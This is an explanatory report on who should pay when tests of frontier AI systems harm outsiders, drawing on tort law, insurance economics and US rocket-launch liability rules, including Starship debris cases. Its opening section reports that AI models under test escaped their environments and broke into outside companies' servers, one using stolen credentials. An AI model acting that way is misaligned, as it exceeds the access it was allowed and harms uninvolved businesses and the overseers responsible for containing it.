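# Who should pay when testing a frontier AI system harms outsiders

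## How an AI test can harm outsiders, and who might pay

Companies that build frontier AI systems (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, with the software that lets them act) test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before and during release. Several times in 2026, these tests led to a model breaking into the computers of a business that had never agreed to take part, which raises the question of who should bear the cost. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, a report for the Associated Press, describes how an OpenAI system left its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed break-ins by their own models.

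Much of the early argument was about crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 40-year-old US statute against hacking, punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that a model's intentions would be hard to attribute to the company behind it. Payment, however, is mostly a matter for tort law, the part of civil law under which people sue those who harmed them, and they usually do not have to prove that anyone meant harm. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has told lawmakers that he opposes the "liability exemption" he said the AI labs were asking for.

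### Who runs the tests, and whom they can reach

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or to find out what harm it can do. Red-teamers may be the developer's own staff or outside testers. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had snapshots of the model from different points in its training and safety work, so some of the versions they tested lacked the finished safeguards. A model has few ways to affect anyone else when red-teamers only type prompts into a chat window, but it has many when it can also run code and connect to a network.

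Pre-release evaluation tests a model's abilities and conduct before the developer offers it to users. It overlaps with red-teaming, and the developer, a hired company or a government body may run it. Testers often switch safeguards off at this stage because a model that refuses to hack will do badly on a hacking test however able it is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, notes that developers' safety policies commonly aim for evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards included in released models.

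With the refusals gone, outsiders depend on the test environment being isolated, and that isolation can be incomplete by accident or by design. OpenAI (2026) gives an example of each. Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, meant to seal its environment off from the internet but misconfigured it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave the models internet access to make the conditions closer to a real attacker's. A model with internet access could harm almost anyone else who is online.

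Staged deployment means releasing a model to successively larger groups, with checks between the stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a sequence that starts with research in sandboxes (sealed computing environments), moves to closely monitored use by staff, and ends with release to the public, with protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. The developer runs every stage, normally with safeguards on, but the model is now doing real work. Each stage is also a test. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited use by its own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that it paused access as a result. A model can do damage without reaching the public, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* when discussing company-wide risk in general.

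"Third party" means different things in AI evaluation and in liability law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. In liability law, a third party is someone harmed by an activity who took no part in it and agreed to none of its risks. A business whose server is damaged by a test is therefore a third party in the legal sense, while the independent tester is an evaluator.

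### The possible payers

The developer is the obvious candidate to pay, because it trained the model, usually has the most money, and in many cases chose the test. The evaluator is another candidate, because it may have written the task, set the boundaries and been watching when things went wrong. Often both contribute to the same test. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its systems on site.

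The host, which runs the machines and network used for the test, might also pay. It may be the developer, the evaluator, or a cloud company that knows nothing about the test. An insurer pays if somebody bought a policy that covers the event. Taxpayers pay if the tester is a public body such as AISI, or if a government has promised to meet certain claims.

If none of these pays, the victim bears the loss by default. The victim's own insurer may cover it, and can then usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give assessors access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so outsiders will struggle to find out how the other parties agreed beforehand to split the risk.

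### Fault, promises and limits

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, hesitantly compared the labs to a tiger owner who put no lock on the cage. That is an argument from negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in this case by not fitting a lock. But keeping wild animals is a standard example of strict liability, an older rule under which the owner pays even if the lock was good and the tiger broke it.

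Much depends on whether courts treat an AI test as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that includes keeping wild animals and storing explosives. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think it conceivable that frontier development could qualify, but they note that courts are slow to add to the category. Negligence is the likelier starting point. Two years before the 2026 break-ins, they described a hypothetical case in which researchers assessing a model's capabilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the containment and spreads to millions of machines. They wrote that the company might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. A defendant can often defeat a negligence claim by showing that nobody could have foreseen the injury, but each publicized break-in makes that harder to show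 for the next one.

Three other devices move the bill around or limit it:

- **Indemnification** is a promise to pay claims that would otherwise fall on someone else. A town that hires a fireworks company might promise to pay any spectator who gets burnt.
- **A liability cap** is a fixed limit on what a liable party must pay for one event. With a cap of $100 million and a loss of $150 million, the last $50 million falls on the victims unless someone else covers it.
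- **A cross-waiver** is an agreement in which each participant gives up claims against the others for its own losses. Two firms that share a workshop might agree that each will repair its own machines, whoever started the fire. The neighbour whose roof burned signed nothing and can sue them both.

US law for commercial rocket launches combines compulsory insurance and cross-waivers with a limited form of federal indemnification for very large losses.

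### What care is worth to the firm that must take it

These rules change how firms behave. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of causing outsiders a $200 million loss, and the firm can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $2 million on better containment. The expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $4 million to $1 million. A firm that would have to pay the whole loss will spend the $2 million, because doing so reduces its expected loss by $3 million.

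Now suppose the firm has only $50 million to lose. A court can order it to pay $200 million but cannot collect more than the firm has. Taking the step would cut the firm's expected payment from $1 million to $0.25 million. That saving of $0.75 million is less than the step costs, so the firm skips it, even though the danger to outsiders is the same as before. If the loss occurs, outsiders recover at most $50 million of the $200 million.

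Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In the standard treatment, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society is best off when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible, but an injurer under strict liability minimises *x + p(x)* × min(*y*, *h*), where min means the smaller of the two. Whenever *y* is below *h*, the injurer takes too little care. It may also take up risky activities it should avoid, because it does not face their full cost.

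Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. In the invented example, the step under strict liability cuts the firm's exposure from 2% to 0.5%, so it pays for itself only if the firm has at least $133 million at stake. Under negligence, if a court would accept the step as reasonable care, taking it removes the firm's exposure completely, and the break-even point drops to $100 million. A firm with $120 million would therefore take the step only under negligence, while the $50 million firm would skip it under both rules. However, under negligence, victims get nothing when a careful test harms them anyway.

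The biggest developers could presumably pay a $200 million judgment, but a small non-profit evaluator could not. Very large disasters are a problem even for big developers because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, damages give a company no financial reason to guard against harm beyond its total resources.

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy liability insurance. The $50 million firm expects to pay $1 million if it goes uninsured. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $4 million, or $1 million if it also spent $2 million on the precautionary step, and most of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would never have borne. This is the argument for making insurance compulsory. Whether compulsory insurance improves care depends on what the insurer can observe, according to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An insurer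 that can check the containment will charge less to a firm that has improved it. An insurer that cannot check must charge the same either way, so a fully covered firm gains nothing by being careful. This weakening of care when someone else pays for the harm is called moral hazard.

| Firm in the invented example | Expected cost without the step | Expected cost with it (before the $2m) | Saving | Takes the $2m step? |
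|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $200m | $4m | $1m | $3m | Yes |
| Has $50m, no insurance | $1m | $0.25m | $0.75m | No |
| Has $50m, full cover, insurer can check | $4m premium | $1m premium | $3m | Yes |
| Has $50m, full cover, insurer cannot check | $4m premium | $4m premium | None | No |

*The first two rows assume strict liability; premiums equal expected losses, with nothing added for the insurer's costs.*

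It is unclear which of the last two rows fits AI testing. The contrast in the 1986 paper was between safety devices, which an insurer can verify cheaply, and conduct, such as how well a power company trains its operators. An insurer could probably confirm that a test network has no route to the internet, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the engineers on duty stop a run when something looks odd.

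Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how much care the insured take. Both rules can shut out people whose activity is worth its risks but who cannot afford the premium or show the assets. Among AI testers, small independent evaluators would be shut out first. Another remedy in the 1986 paper avoids this by extending liability to a richer party with some control over the injurer. In AI testing, this would make the developer liable for the evaluator's accidents.

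### Why contracts cannot settle it

Developers, evaluators and hosts can divide losses among themselves by contract however they like, because they know each other and can agree a price before the test starts. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give such contracts wide latitude, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract with anyone involved and probably could not have made one. In one of Irregular's tests, for example, the target's invented name matched a real web domain, so neither the testers nor the domain's owner knew there was anyone to negotiate with.

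The victim's rights come from the duty to take reasonable care, not from a contract, and van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this duty is owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. A waiver between developer and evaluator therefore settles only which of them bears the loss, and the victim can still sue either. Insurance cannot replace that duty. Weil and Arnold argue that companies that do not expect to be liable have no reason to insure against harming others, and that even a legal requirement to insure would stop reflecting the real risk.

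### Paying victims without losing the tests

Liability works as a kind of insurance for victims, as Shavell puts it in a survey of accident law, and gives the people running the test a reason to be careful. But a useful test also benefits people who pay nothing for it. If an evaluation finds a dangerous ability before release, the gain goes largely to the public, so a firm that bears every cost of testing but gets only a fraction of the benefit will test too little and may test less realistically. By late August 2026, labs and security firms were already reconsidering how they test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

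Weil and Arnold dispute that liability is generally bad for innovation. It leaves companies to find the cheapest effective precaution, and the two expect excessive litigation to be least of a worry where the trigger for a claim is clear and rare. A break-in during a test seems to fit that description fairly well. Still, the conflict is real, and two more made-up numbers added to the invented example can illustrate it. Suppose the test is worth $2.5 million to a firm that can pay any judgment, and another $5 million to the public. Under strict liability, the firm faces $2 million for containment plus $1 million of remaining expected loss, so it cancels a test worth $7.5 million in all. Under negligence, it pays only the $2 million and goes ahead, leaving the $1 million of expected loss with outsiders who were never asked. A public payment for that $1 million would get the test run and the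 victims compensated. The payment would have to depend on proof that the firm had spent the $2 million on containment, because a firm that expects taxpayers to cover the loss either way saves money by skipping containment.

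## US launch law: insurance, waivers and a federal layer

US law already makes public money available to outsiders harmed by commercial rocket launches. A launch company must hold a licence, buy insurance and exchange waivers with the other firms involved in the flight. If an accident costs outsiders more than the insurance covers, the federal government may pay roughly the next $4 billion.

The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 gave the Department of Transportation the power to license private launches, and Congress added the risk-sharing scheme by amendment in 1988. The department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the scheme. The statute is in sections 50914 and 50915 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code. The FAA's detailed rules are in Part 440 of its regulations, *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, and the current text is in the eCFR, the government's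 online edition of federal regulations.

Congress acted mainly to help a young industry. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), Congress wanted US launch companies to be able to compete while keeping the cost to taxpayers low. Some of their foreign rivals had governments that promised to cover large claims. Treaties were another motive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains, because they make the launching country liable for damage its space objects do to other countries. The US government could therefore have to pay for a private company's accident, and compulsory insurance that also covers the government gives taxpayers some protection.

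### How the FAA sets the insurance

Anyone launching from the United States needs a licence, as do US citizens launching from abroad. The FAA reviews safety, the payload, the environmental effects and any national security or foreign policy problems. The applicant must also show the FAA that it can pay for damage before the launch can begin.

The amount of insurance required depends on the FAA's estimate of the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss likely enough to require insurance, not the worst case. Losses to third parties count if their probability is at least one in ten million. For government property and government staff working on the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000. The FAA's *Report to Congress* on its method attributes the difference to the government accepting more risk in supporting launches than the uninvolved public does.

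To calculate the third-party figure, the FAA simulates thousands of accidents in which the rocket fails at different moments. For each accident, it estimates the probability, where every fragment lands and the number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries). It then finds the number of casualties that the launch has a one in ten million chance of reaching or exceeding, multiplies it by a fixed sum per casualty and allows for property damage. The fixed sum was $3 million in 1988 and had not changed by 2024.

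Suppose a hypothetical launch has a one in a million chance of causing ten or more casualties and a one in ten million chance of causing 30 or more. The FAA's threshold is one in ten million, so it would use 30 casualties, which at $3 million each comes to $90 million. With another $10 million for property, the company must insure for $100 million. If the threshold were one in a million, the FAA would use ten casualties, and the requirement would drop to $40 million. If the threshold stayed the same but each casualty counted for $6 million, the requirement would rise to $190 million. The administrative choices of threshold and value per casualty therefore affect the required insurance about as much as the rocket does.

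Congress also capped the cover a company must buy at $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property, or less if the world market does not sell that much at a reasonable cost. The dollar caps seldom reduce the required cover. In January 2012, GAO found that the requirement averaged about $99 million and ranged from $23 million to $267 million. But if insurers pulled out after a bad accident, the market cap could reduce the required cover sharply, and the federal layer would then start at a lower amount.

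### One policy for everyone on the flight

The launch company buys the policy, but the policy must also protect its customers, its contractors and subcontractors, the customers' contractors, the employees of all these firms, and the federal government and its staff and contractors. A homeowner whose roof is hit by debris could sue the launch company, the engine maker or the satellite's owner, and the same policy would cover the claim.

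Both sections deal with who pays once somebody is liable. They don't create a new right to compensation or settle whether negligence or strict liability applies, so the householder still needs a valid claim. Federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over these claims.

Part 440 limits the insurer's grounds for refusing to pay. The insurer must pay from the first dollar, unless the launch company has set aside money for a deductible. It must pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt or has not paid the premium. If one insured firm breaks the policy's terms, the insurer may refuse to cover that firm but must continue to cover the others. These conditions address the problem of judgment-proof firms, at least up to the insured amount, because victims' compensation no longer depends on the firm's remaining assets.

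However, the cover applies only to bodily injury and damage to *tangible* property. If a scheme for AI tests copied this wording, a business that lost only data or trade secrets, as might happen in an AI break-in, would probably have no covered claim.

### How the waivers pass down the chain

Launch law requires cross-waivers, in which the participants in a launch give up claims against each other regardless of fault. The waivers also cover injuries to each participant's own employees. If a faulty valve destroys a rocket and a $300 million satellite, the satellite's owner cannot recover its loss from the launch company or the valve maker, so it must buy its own insurance if it wants protection. If a technician is hurt and sues another firm on the launch, the technician's employer has to reimburse that firm.

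A waiver would be of little use if a subcontractor could ignore it, so Part 440 in the eCFR makes each participant pass the terms down:

- The launch company must get waivers from its contractors, its subcontractors and its direct customers.
- Each customer must get them from its own contractors, its own subcontractors and anyone to whom it has sold space on the payload.
- A launch company or direct customer that fails to pass the terms down properly must cover the other parties against the claims that get through.

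The federal government joins the waivers when its staff, contractors or property are involved. It waives claims for damage to its property only above the amount the launch company had to insure. None of the waivers covers wilful misconduct.

The insurer must also waive subrogation against everyone the policy protects, except where the government or its agents committed wilful misconduct. So after paying the householder, it cannot recover the money from the valve maker. Without this rule, the firms could still sue each other through their insurers, and each might want its own policy against the same accident.

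The waivers do not bind third parties, so it matters who counts as one. Government staff working on the launch count as third parties, but the launch company's employees do not. GAO asked for more guidance on when a spaceport operator, which hosts the launch, is a third party and when it is a participant. The FAA responded by adding an explanation to its briefings for applicants. The same question could arise for a company that hosts an AI test.

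### The federal layer

If third-party claims against the launch company and the other private firms involved exceed the required insurance, the government may pay the excess, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) put the inflation-adjusted limit at $3.1 billion that year. Consumer prices have risen by about a third since then, so the limit should now be around $4 billion.

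The text of section 50915, in PolicyRisk's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, allows the government to pay claims above the insurance only if Congress has already set money aside or passes a law to provide it, so payment is not guaranteed. Once a court decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate can then use a fast-track procedure to vote on it. According to GAO, the government has no legal liability until Congress provides the money, although some insurers told the auditors that they expected it to pay.

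The $1.5 billion limit on the federal layer rises with inflation, but a separate clause caps the compensation plan for a single event at $1.5 billion without mentioning inflation. Read literally, that clause limits a plan to well under half of what the layer now allows, and Congress would need to pass separate legislation to provide the rest.

The federal layer covers losses caused by the licence holder's ordinary negligence, but not those caused by its wilful misconduct. This exclusion keeps taxpayers from paying for a company's deliberate wrongdoing, but it also leaves the people who were hurt with only the insurance and whatever the company owns.

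The government may pay from the first dollar in two situations. One is when the policy has a standard exclusion for a risk because nobody sells cover for it at a reasonable price. The other is when the insurance period has ended. For an orbital launch, that is normally 30 days after ignition or payload separation, whichever is later.

The federal layer also applies only if the FAA receives a complete licence application by 30 September 2028. Congress has postponed this deadline nine times since 1999, most recently in the defence bill of December 2024. In 2013 and 2014 it acted only after the previous deadline had passed. The insurance requirement and the waivers between companies do not expire.

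### One launch, three losses

The hypothetical launch described earlier needs $100 million of insurance. This example adds a federal limit of $4 billion above that and assumes the launch company is liable but has not committed wilful misconduct.

| Loss to outsiders | Insurer pays | Government pays, if Congress votes the full amount | Left with the launch company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | $60m | Nothing | Nothing |
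| $900m | $100m | $800m | Nothing |
| $5bn | $100m | $4bn | $900m |

*The example leaves out legal costs and any extra insurance the company chose to buy.*

In the $60 million loss, the company's direct cost is the premium it paid before the launch. Brokers and an insurer told GAO that third-party insurance costs about 1% or less of the amount insured, so the premium here would be up to $1 million.

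In the case of the $900 million loss, the victims recover everything if Congress appropriates the money. If it doesn't, the company still owes the $800 million, because the federal layer is meant to pay the company's debt and doesn't cancel it. A rich company could pay that amount, but a start-up with $50 million could not, and its victims would lose $750 million.

If claims total $5 billion, the company or whoever else is legally liable owes the last $900 million. Unlike the nuclear industry's liability cap, this scheme limits the government's contribution, not the victims' claims. That difference helps victims only if someone liable has the money. If the government paid no more than the $1.5 billion allowed in a compensation plan, the liable parties would owe $3.4 billion.

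### Test flights under an experimental permit

Flights under an experimental permit do not get the federal layer. Section 50915 ends, "This section does not apply to permits", a sentence Congress added in 2004. A permit holder must still buy the insurance the FAA requires and sign the waivers, but the government does not pay claims that exceed the insurance. If the $900 million accident happened on a permitted flight, the company would owe $800 million itself.

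Congress created permits for reusable suborbital rockets that fly to test new designs, show that a design meets the licensing requirements, or train crews. A company flies under a permit to learn whether its vehicle works before selling rides on it, so a permitted flight is the closest thing in launch law to a pre-release evaluation of an AI model. Congress's decision to exclude permitted flights from public backing is therefore a problem for anyone who cites launch law as a precedent for publicly backing AI tests.

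A test flight under a full licence does qualify for the federal layer, and SpaceX has flown its Starship test flights under licence. Eligibility therefore depends on the type of authorisation, not on whether the flight is a test. A permit involves a lighter review than a licence, so the rule can be read as a bargain in which a company accepts more scrutiny and gets more public cover, though section 50915 does not give that as the reason. If AI testing followed the same pattern, an evaluation that a regulator had examined closely might qualify for public money, while a quick experiment inside a lab would have to rely on insurance and the lab's own funds.

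### Is the insured amount right?

The public's exposure begins at the maximum probable loss. If the FAA sets that figure too low, taxpayers take on risk that a private insurer should carry, while too high a figure makes launch companies buy insurance they do not need.

GAO had three main complaints in 2012. The FAA had used $3 million per casualty since 1988 without adjusting for inflation. It added 50% to the cost of casualties to cover property damage, though a launch could destroy expensive property and injure very few people. And it worked from a single accident scenario, while insurers dealing with rare disasters commonly ran tens of thousands of simulations. FAA officials replied that their method was conservative and that better modelling might not help much, because the probabilities were rough estimates. They said informal checks had supported the method, but they had kept no records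 that GAO could examine.

The FAA has since switched to the simulations described above and reduced its allowance for property damage. These changes corrected errors that had made companies buy too much cover, and GAO found in 2017 that both tended to lower the required insurance. But the FAA left the cost of a casualty at $3 million, which was probably too low and so made companies buy too little cover. A research institute working for the FAA had suggested roughly doubling that figure.

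A later GAO report, *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), found that the FAA had changed its method without re-examining the thresholds of one in ten million and one in 100,000. Three of the report's four recommendations are still listed as open. In September 2025, the FAA said it planned to propose changes to Part 440 in early 2026, but the eCFR text of August 2026 still has the old thresholds.

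Industry wants a less cautious main threshold. *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by the FAA Part 440 SpARC, an advisory committee drawn largely from the launch and insurance industries, recommended changing it to one in a million and keeping the $3 million. The committee made a good point about the existing number, which the FAA chose in 1996 because it was small enough to make companies buy some insurance. The FAA reasoned that launches from federal sites were so safe that a threshold of one in a million would produce a maximum probable loss of zero, and it did not think Congress wanted that.

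If the FAA's probabilities are right, the committee's proposal would cost taxpayers very little. With a one in ten million chance that claims exceed the insurance, and at most $4 billion to pay when they do, the expected federal cost is no more than $400 per launch. At one in a million, it is no more than $4,000. In the invented example, the looser threshold would cut the required cover by $60 million and might save the company up to $600,000 in premiums. But no one can check the probabilities against experience. If the true chance of exceeding the insurance were one in 10,000, the expected federal cost would be up to $400,000 per launch.

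### A promise nobody has tested

No claim is known to have reached the federal layer. GAO reported in 2012 that no commercial launch anywhere in the world had led to such a claim. In 2024, the SpARC counted about 1,000 US launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public, and said that claims had been a small fraction of the required insurance. Debris from Starship tests has since led to some claims, but they are far below the federal layer.

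The record is reassuring about rocket safety, but it is little evidence that the payment scheme works, because no accident has yet required Congress to vote on a compensation plan or victims to wait for one. An accident large enough to trigger the federal layer would also change the insurance market. Worldwide premiums for this type of cover totaled only about $25 million a year in 2012, so a single large claim could exceed many years of premium income.

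The United States was also less generous than its main competitors of the time. GAO's comparison, which relied on studies from 2002 and 2006, found that the other governments set no upper limit:

| Country | Government cover begins above | Upper limit on government cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The insured amount for that launch, about $99m on average | $1.5bn in 1989 dollars, about $2.7bn in 2012 |
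| China | $100m | None |
| France | €60m, then about $75m | None |
| Russia | $80m or $300m, depending on the rocket | None |

Launch companies told GAO that losing the federal layer would raise their prices and make them less competitive, but GAO could not say how large the effect would be. Insurers were generally willing to cover up to $500 million per launch, about $400 million more than the average requirement, so the private market could have replaced part of the federal layer, but far from all of it.

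### What is left of the incentive to take care

Compulsory insurance encourages care only if premiums reflect the risk. They partly did in 2012, when insurers told GAO that they expected to charge more for new rockets than for ones with long records. They regarded SpaceX's Falcon 9, which then had three successful launches, as riskier than the established Atlas V. But a launch history is a crude measure of care, because an insurer can't learn from it whether engineers skipped an inspection last week.

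The size of the insurance requirement gives companies another reason to be careful, since a company that launches over empty ocean will generally need less insurance than one that launches near a city. The SpARC complained that the FAA reveals too little about its calculations for companies to make full use of this, and wanted the FAA to tell each applicant which factors drove its figure. That seems right, because the requirement cannot change a company's behaviour much if the company does not know how to lower it.

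The waivers weaken participants' incentives to be careful with one another. The valve maker owes nothing for the satellite it destroyed, even if it was careless, and the insurer cannot recover from it what the householder was paid. The valve maker may still lose customers, and each firm has good reason to choose careful partners because it bears its own losses when they fail. This private interest is strong in launching, since an accident that drops debris on outsiders has nearly always destroyed the launch company's own rocket and its customer's cargo too. AI testing lacks this protection because a model that breaks into somebody else's server does not damage the developer's hardware, and the developer may even learn something useful.

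The federal layer removes most of the company's financial reason to make a $900 million accident less likely than a $100 million one. If Congress pays, the company's uninsured liability is zero in both cases. The company is liable again for losses above the layer, but this gives it little incentive if it is judgment-proof. The government's promise to pay can also discourage people from studying the risk. One expert told GAO that nobody had built credible models of launch disasters because the government covered the losses, and thought the private sector might build such models if it had to bear those losses itself.

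### Safety rules fill the gap

Congress relied on safety regulation rather than liability to keep launches safe. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001 per launch and sets the same limit separately for reentry. The risk to any individual member of the public may be no more than about one in a million. The limit on expected casualties and the insurance requirement are based on the same curve. The area under the curve is the expected number of casualties, while the maximum probable loss depends on the curve's far end. A company must first meet the safety limits and then insure against the damage that a permissible launch could still do.

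The FAA can make exceptions to its risk limits. In July 2024, its *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* let SpaceX's Starship flights use separate limits for launch and reentry, even though their path stopped just short of orbit. A flight could therefore carry twice the total risk allowed under the ordinary rule.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to be careful, because insurance cannot absorb its consequences. The FAA can suspend or revoke a company's licence, which stops it from earning money. It can also fine companies up to $100,000 per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. In 2024, it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two launches. That is a small sum for SpaceX, so the threat of being grounded is presumably the stronger deterrent.

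Regulating launches takes staff and independence. The FAA's space office had 158 people in August 2024, about two-thirds of them working on licences, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has told the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, both to protect the public and to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches, so the officials who decide how much risk is acceptable must also help the industry grow.

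The FAA is changing its launch safety rules. In October 2026, it adopted a policy that accepts more risk to aircraft from falling debris and drops a rolling limit meant to contain that risk (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). In November, it proposed new ways for companies to show that they protect the public against accidents with multiple casualties (Jspace News, 2026, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*). A broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027. Accidents with many casualties are the most likely to exhaust the insurance, so if the new rules prove weaker, much of the added risk will fall on taxpayers and on victims waiting for Congress to vote.

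## Debris from Starship test flights

SpaceX has been testing its Starship rocket under these launch rules, and parts of it have repeatedly fallen where other people live, fish and fly. The rocket is about 400 feet tall, and its Super Heavy booster lifts an upper stage, also called Starship, which continues towards orbit. SpaceX develops the rocket by flying prototypes, finding out what fails and flying again. Three of the five flights in 2025 ended in unplanned explosions, and boosters failed again in May and November 2026. No injuries to the public have been reported.

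### Where the debris came down

Flight 7, on 16 January 2025, caused the most trouble for outsiders. The upper stage exploded on its way up, and fragments fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey, according to FAA documents described in *We’re Too Close to the Debris*, a ProPublica investigation (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026). Pieces landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, and damaged a car. One resident gathered more than 200 pounds of wreckage, according to *The most powerful rocket ever built exploded over a populated island*, a CNN article reposted by Space4Peace.

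At least 11 planes were inside the danger zone when the rocket blew up. The FAA kept the zone closed for 86 minutes, and some of the planes waiting outside ran low on fuel. Three of them flew through the closed zone with about 450 people on board, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. A controller told the pilot of one, an Iberia jet from Madrid carrying 283 people, that he would be crossing at his own risk. All three planes landed safely.

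In March 2025, the upper stage of Flight 8 exploded too, and debris fell in the Bahamas. The FAA said the debris did no serious damage. Flight 9 lost both stages in May, the booster over the Gulf of Mexico and the upper stage over the Indian Ocean, and pieces of the booster later washed up on Mexican beaches. The other two flights that year passed without incident.

On 13 November 2026, a booster exploded shortly after liftoff, though the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time (PBS News, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*, 2026). Mexican authorities then collected 5.9 kg of material at Playa Bagdad, a beach just across the border from the launch site (El Imparcial, *Suman 5.9 kilos de residuos recolectados en costas de México*, 2026). SpaceX replied that the material was "not clearly from SpaceX operations" (quoted in Dominican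 Republic Post, *Mexico seeks US talks about suspected SpaceX debris*, 2026). Mexico's environmental prosecutor, Profepa, has since confirmed that SpaceX debris is also on the seabed there (Méndez, *Confirma Profepa que existe basura espacial de SpaceX en fondo marino*, 2026).

### What the FAA asked of SpaceX

The FAA required $500 million of liability insurance for Flight 9, according to Zafar's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*, while Space Daily put the figure at $550 million. The extra $50 million probably covers work on the ground, because an earlier Starship licence required $548 million in total, including $500 million for the launch itself, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX’s Starship No Longer Fully Reusable, Requires $548 Million Insurance Coverage*.

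The $500 million is the most third-party insurance the law lets the agency require, so the agency presumably estimated the maximum probable loss at that much or more. This limit weakens the incentive to choose a safer flight path. If a safer path cut the estimate from, say, $900 million to $600 million, the insurance requirement would stay the same, though the insurer might charge less.

The FAA also changed how it handled air traffic. Before Flight 8, it gave pilots 100 minutes' notice of the possible debris zones. Before Flight 9, the British government asked the US to consider changing the launch site or flight path, or the launch time if neither was possible, according to ProPublica. The FAA approved the flight the next day. SpaceX kept its launch site and still flew over the Caribbean, but the FAA made it launch outside peak hours and closed a 1,600-nautical-mile corridor. The closure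 could affect 175 or more flights, and the main airport in Turks and Caicos had to shut during the launch window. These precautions reduced the danger to passengers but made airlines and an airport bear part of the cost of SpaceX's test.

In the same month, the FAA raised the annual limit on Starship launches from five to 25. SpaceX now wants 456, and the FAA began an environmental review of the plan in October 2026, according to YAC News' *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (2026).

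The FAA has not kept Starship grounded for long after its failures. SpaceX flew Flight 8 seven weeks after Flight 7, while the investigation into Flight 7 was still open. The FAA allows this if the rocket's safety systems, such as the one that destroys it when it goes off course, worked as designed. After the booster failure of May 2026, the agency ordered another investigation, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reports that the agency closed it about seven weeks later. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's space office during the 2025 failures, told Vogell and colleagues that the risk had stayed within the agency's limits.

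### Why Washington would get the bill

The 1972 Liability Convention, an international treaty, lets foreign governments claim compensation from a launching state for damage done by its space objects, including falling debris. A launching state is a country that launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The United States is therefore a launching state for Starship, even though a private company builds and flies it.

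Perkins Coie's *Space Flight Liability* (2023), a law firm's guide, sets out the treaty's two standards:

- **On the ground or to an aircraft in flight**, the launching state is "absolutely liable". It must pay even if nobody was careless.
- **In space**, where one country's object damages another's, the launching state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault.

The difference makes sense. Countries with satellites have chosen to take part in a risky activity, and each can harm the others. A family on a Caribbean island gets little from the launch, cannot protect itself and would struggle to prove what went wrong inside the rocket.

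Suppose a piece of Starship destroys a $2 million house in Turks and Caicos. Britain can present a claim to the United States, which owes compensation even if SpaceX took reasonable care or is bankrupt. The insurance SpaceX must carry also covers the government, so the insurer should pay the claim before taxpayers do.

The treaty also sets no upper limit on compensation. If foreign losses exceeded the insurance and Congress refused to fund the federal layer, the United States would still owe the rest under international law. So for foreign victims, the federal layer partly covers a debt the country already has. Governments have no equivalent treaty for harm done by AI tests.

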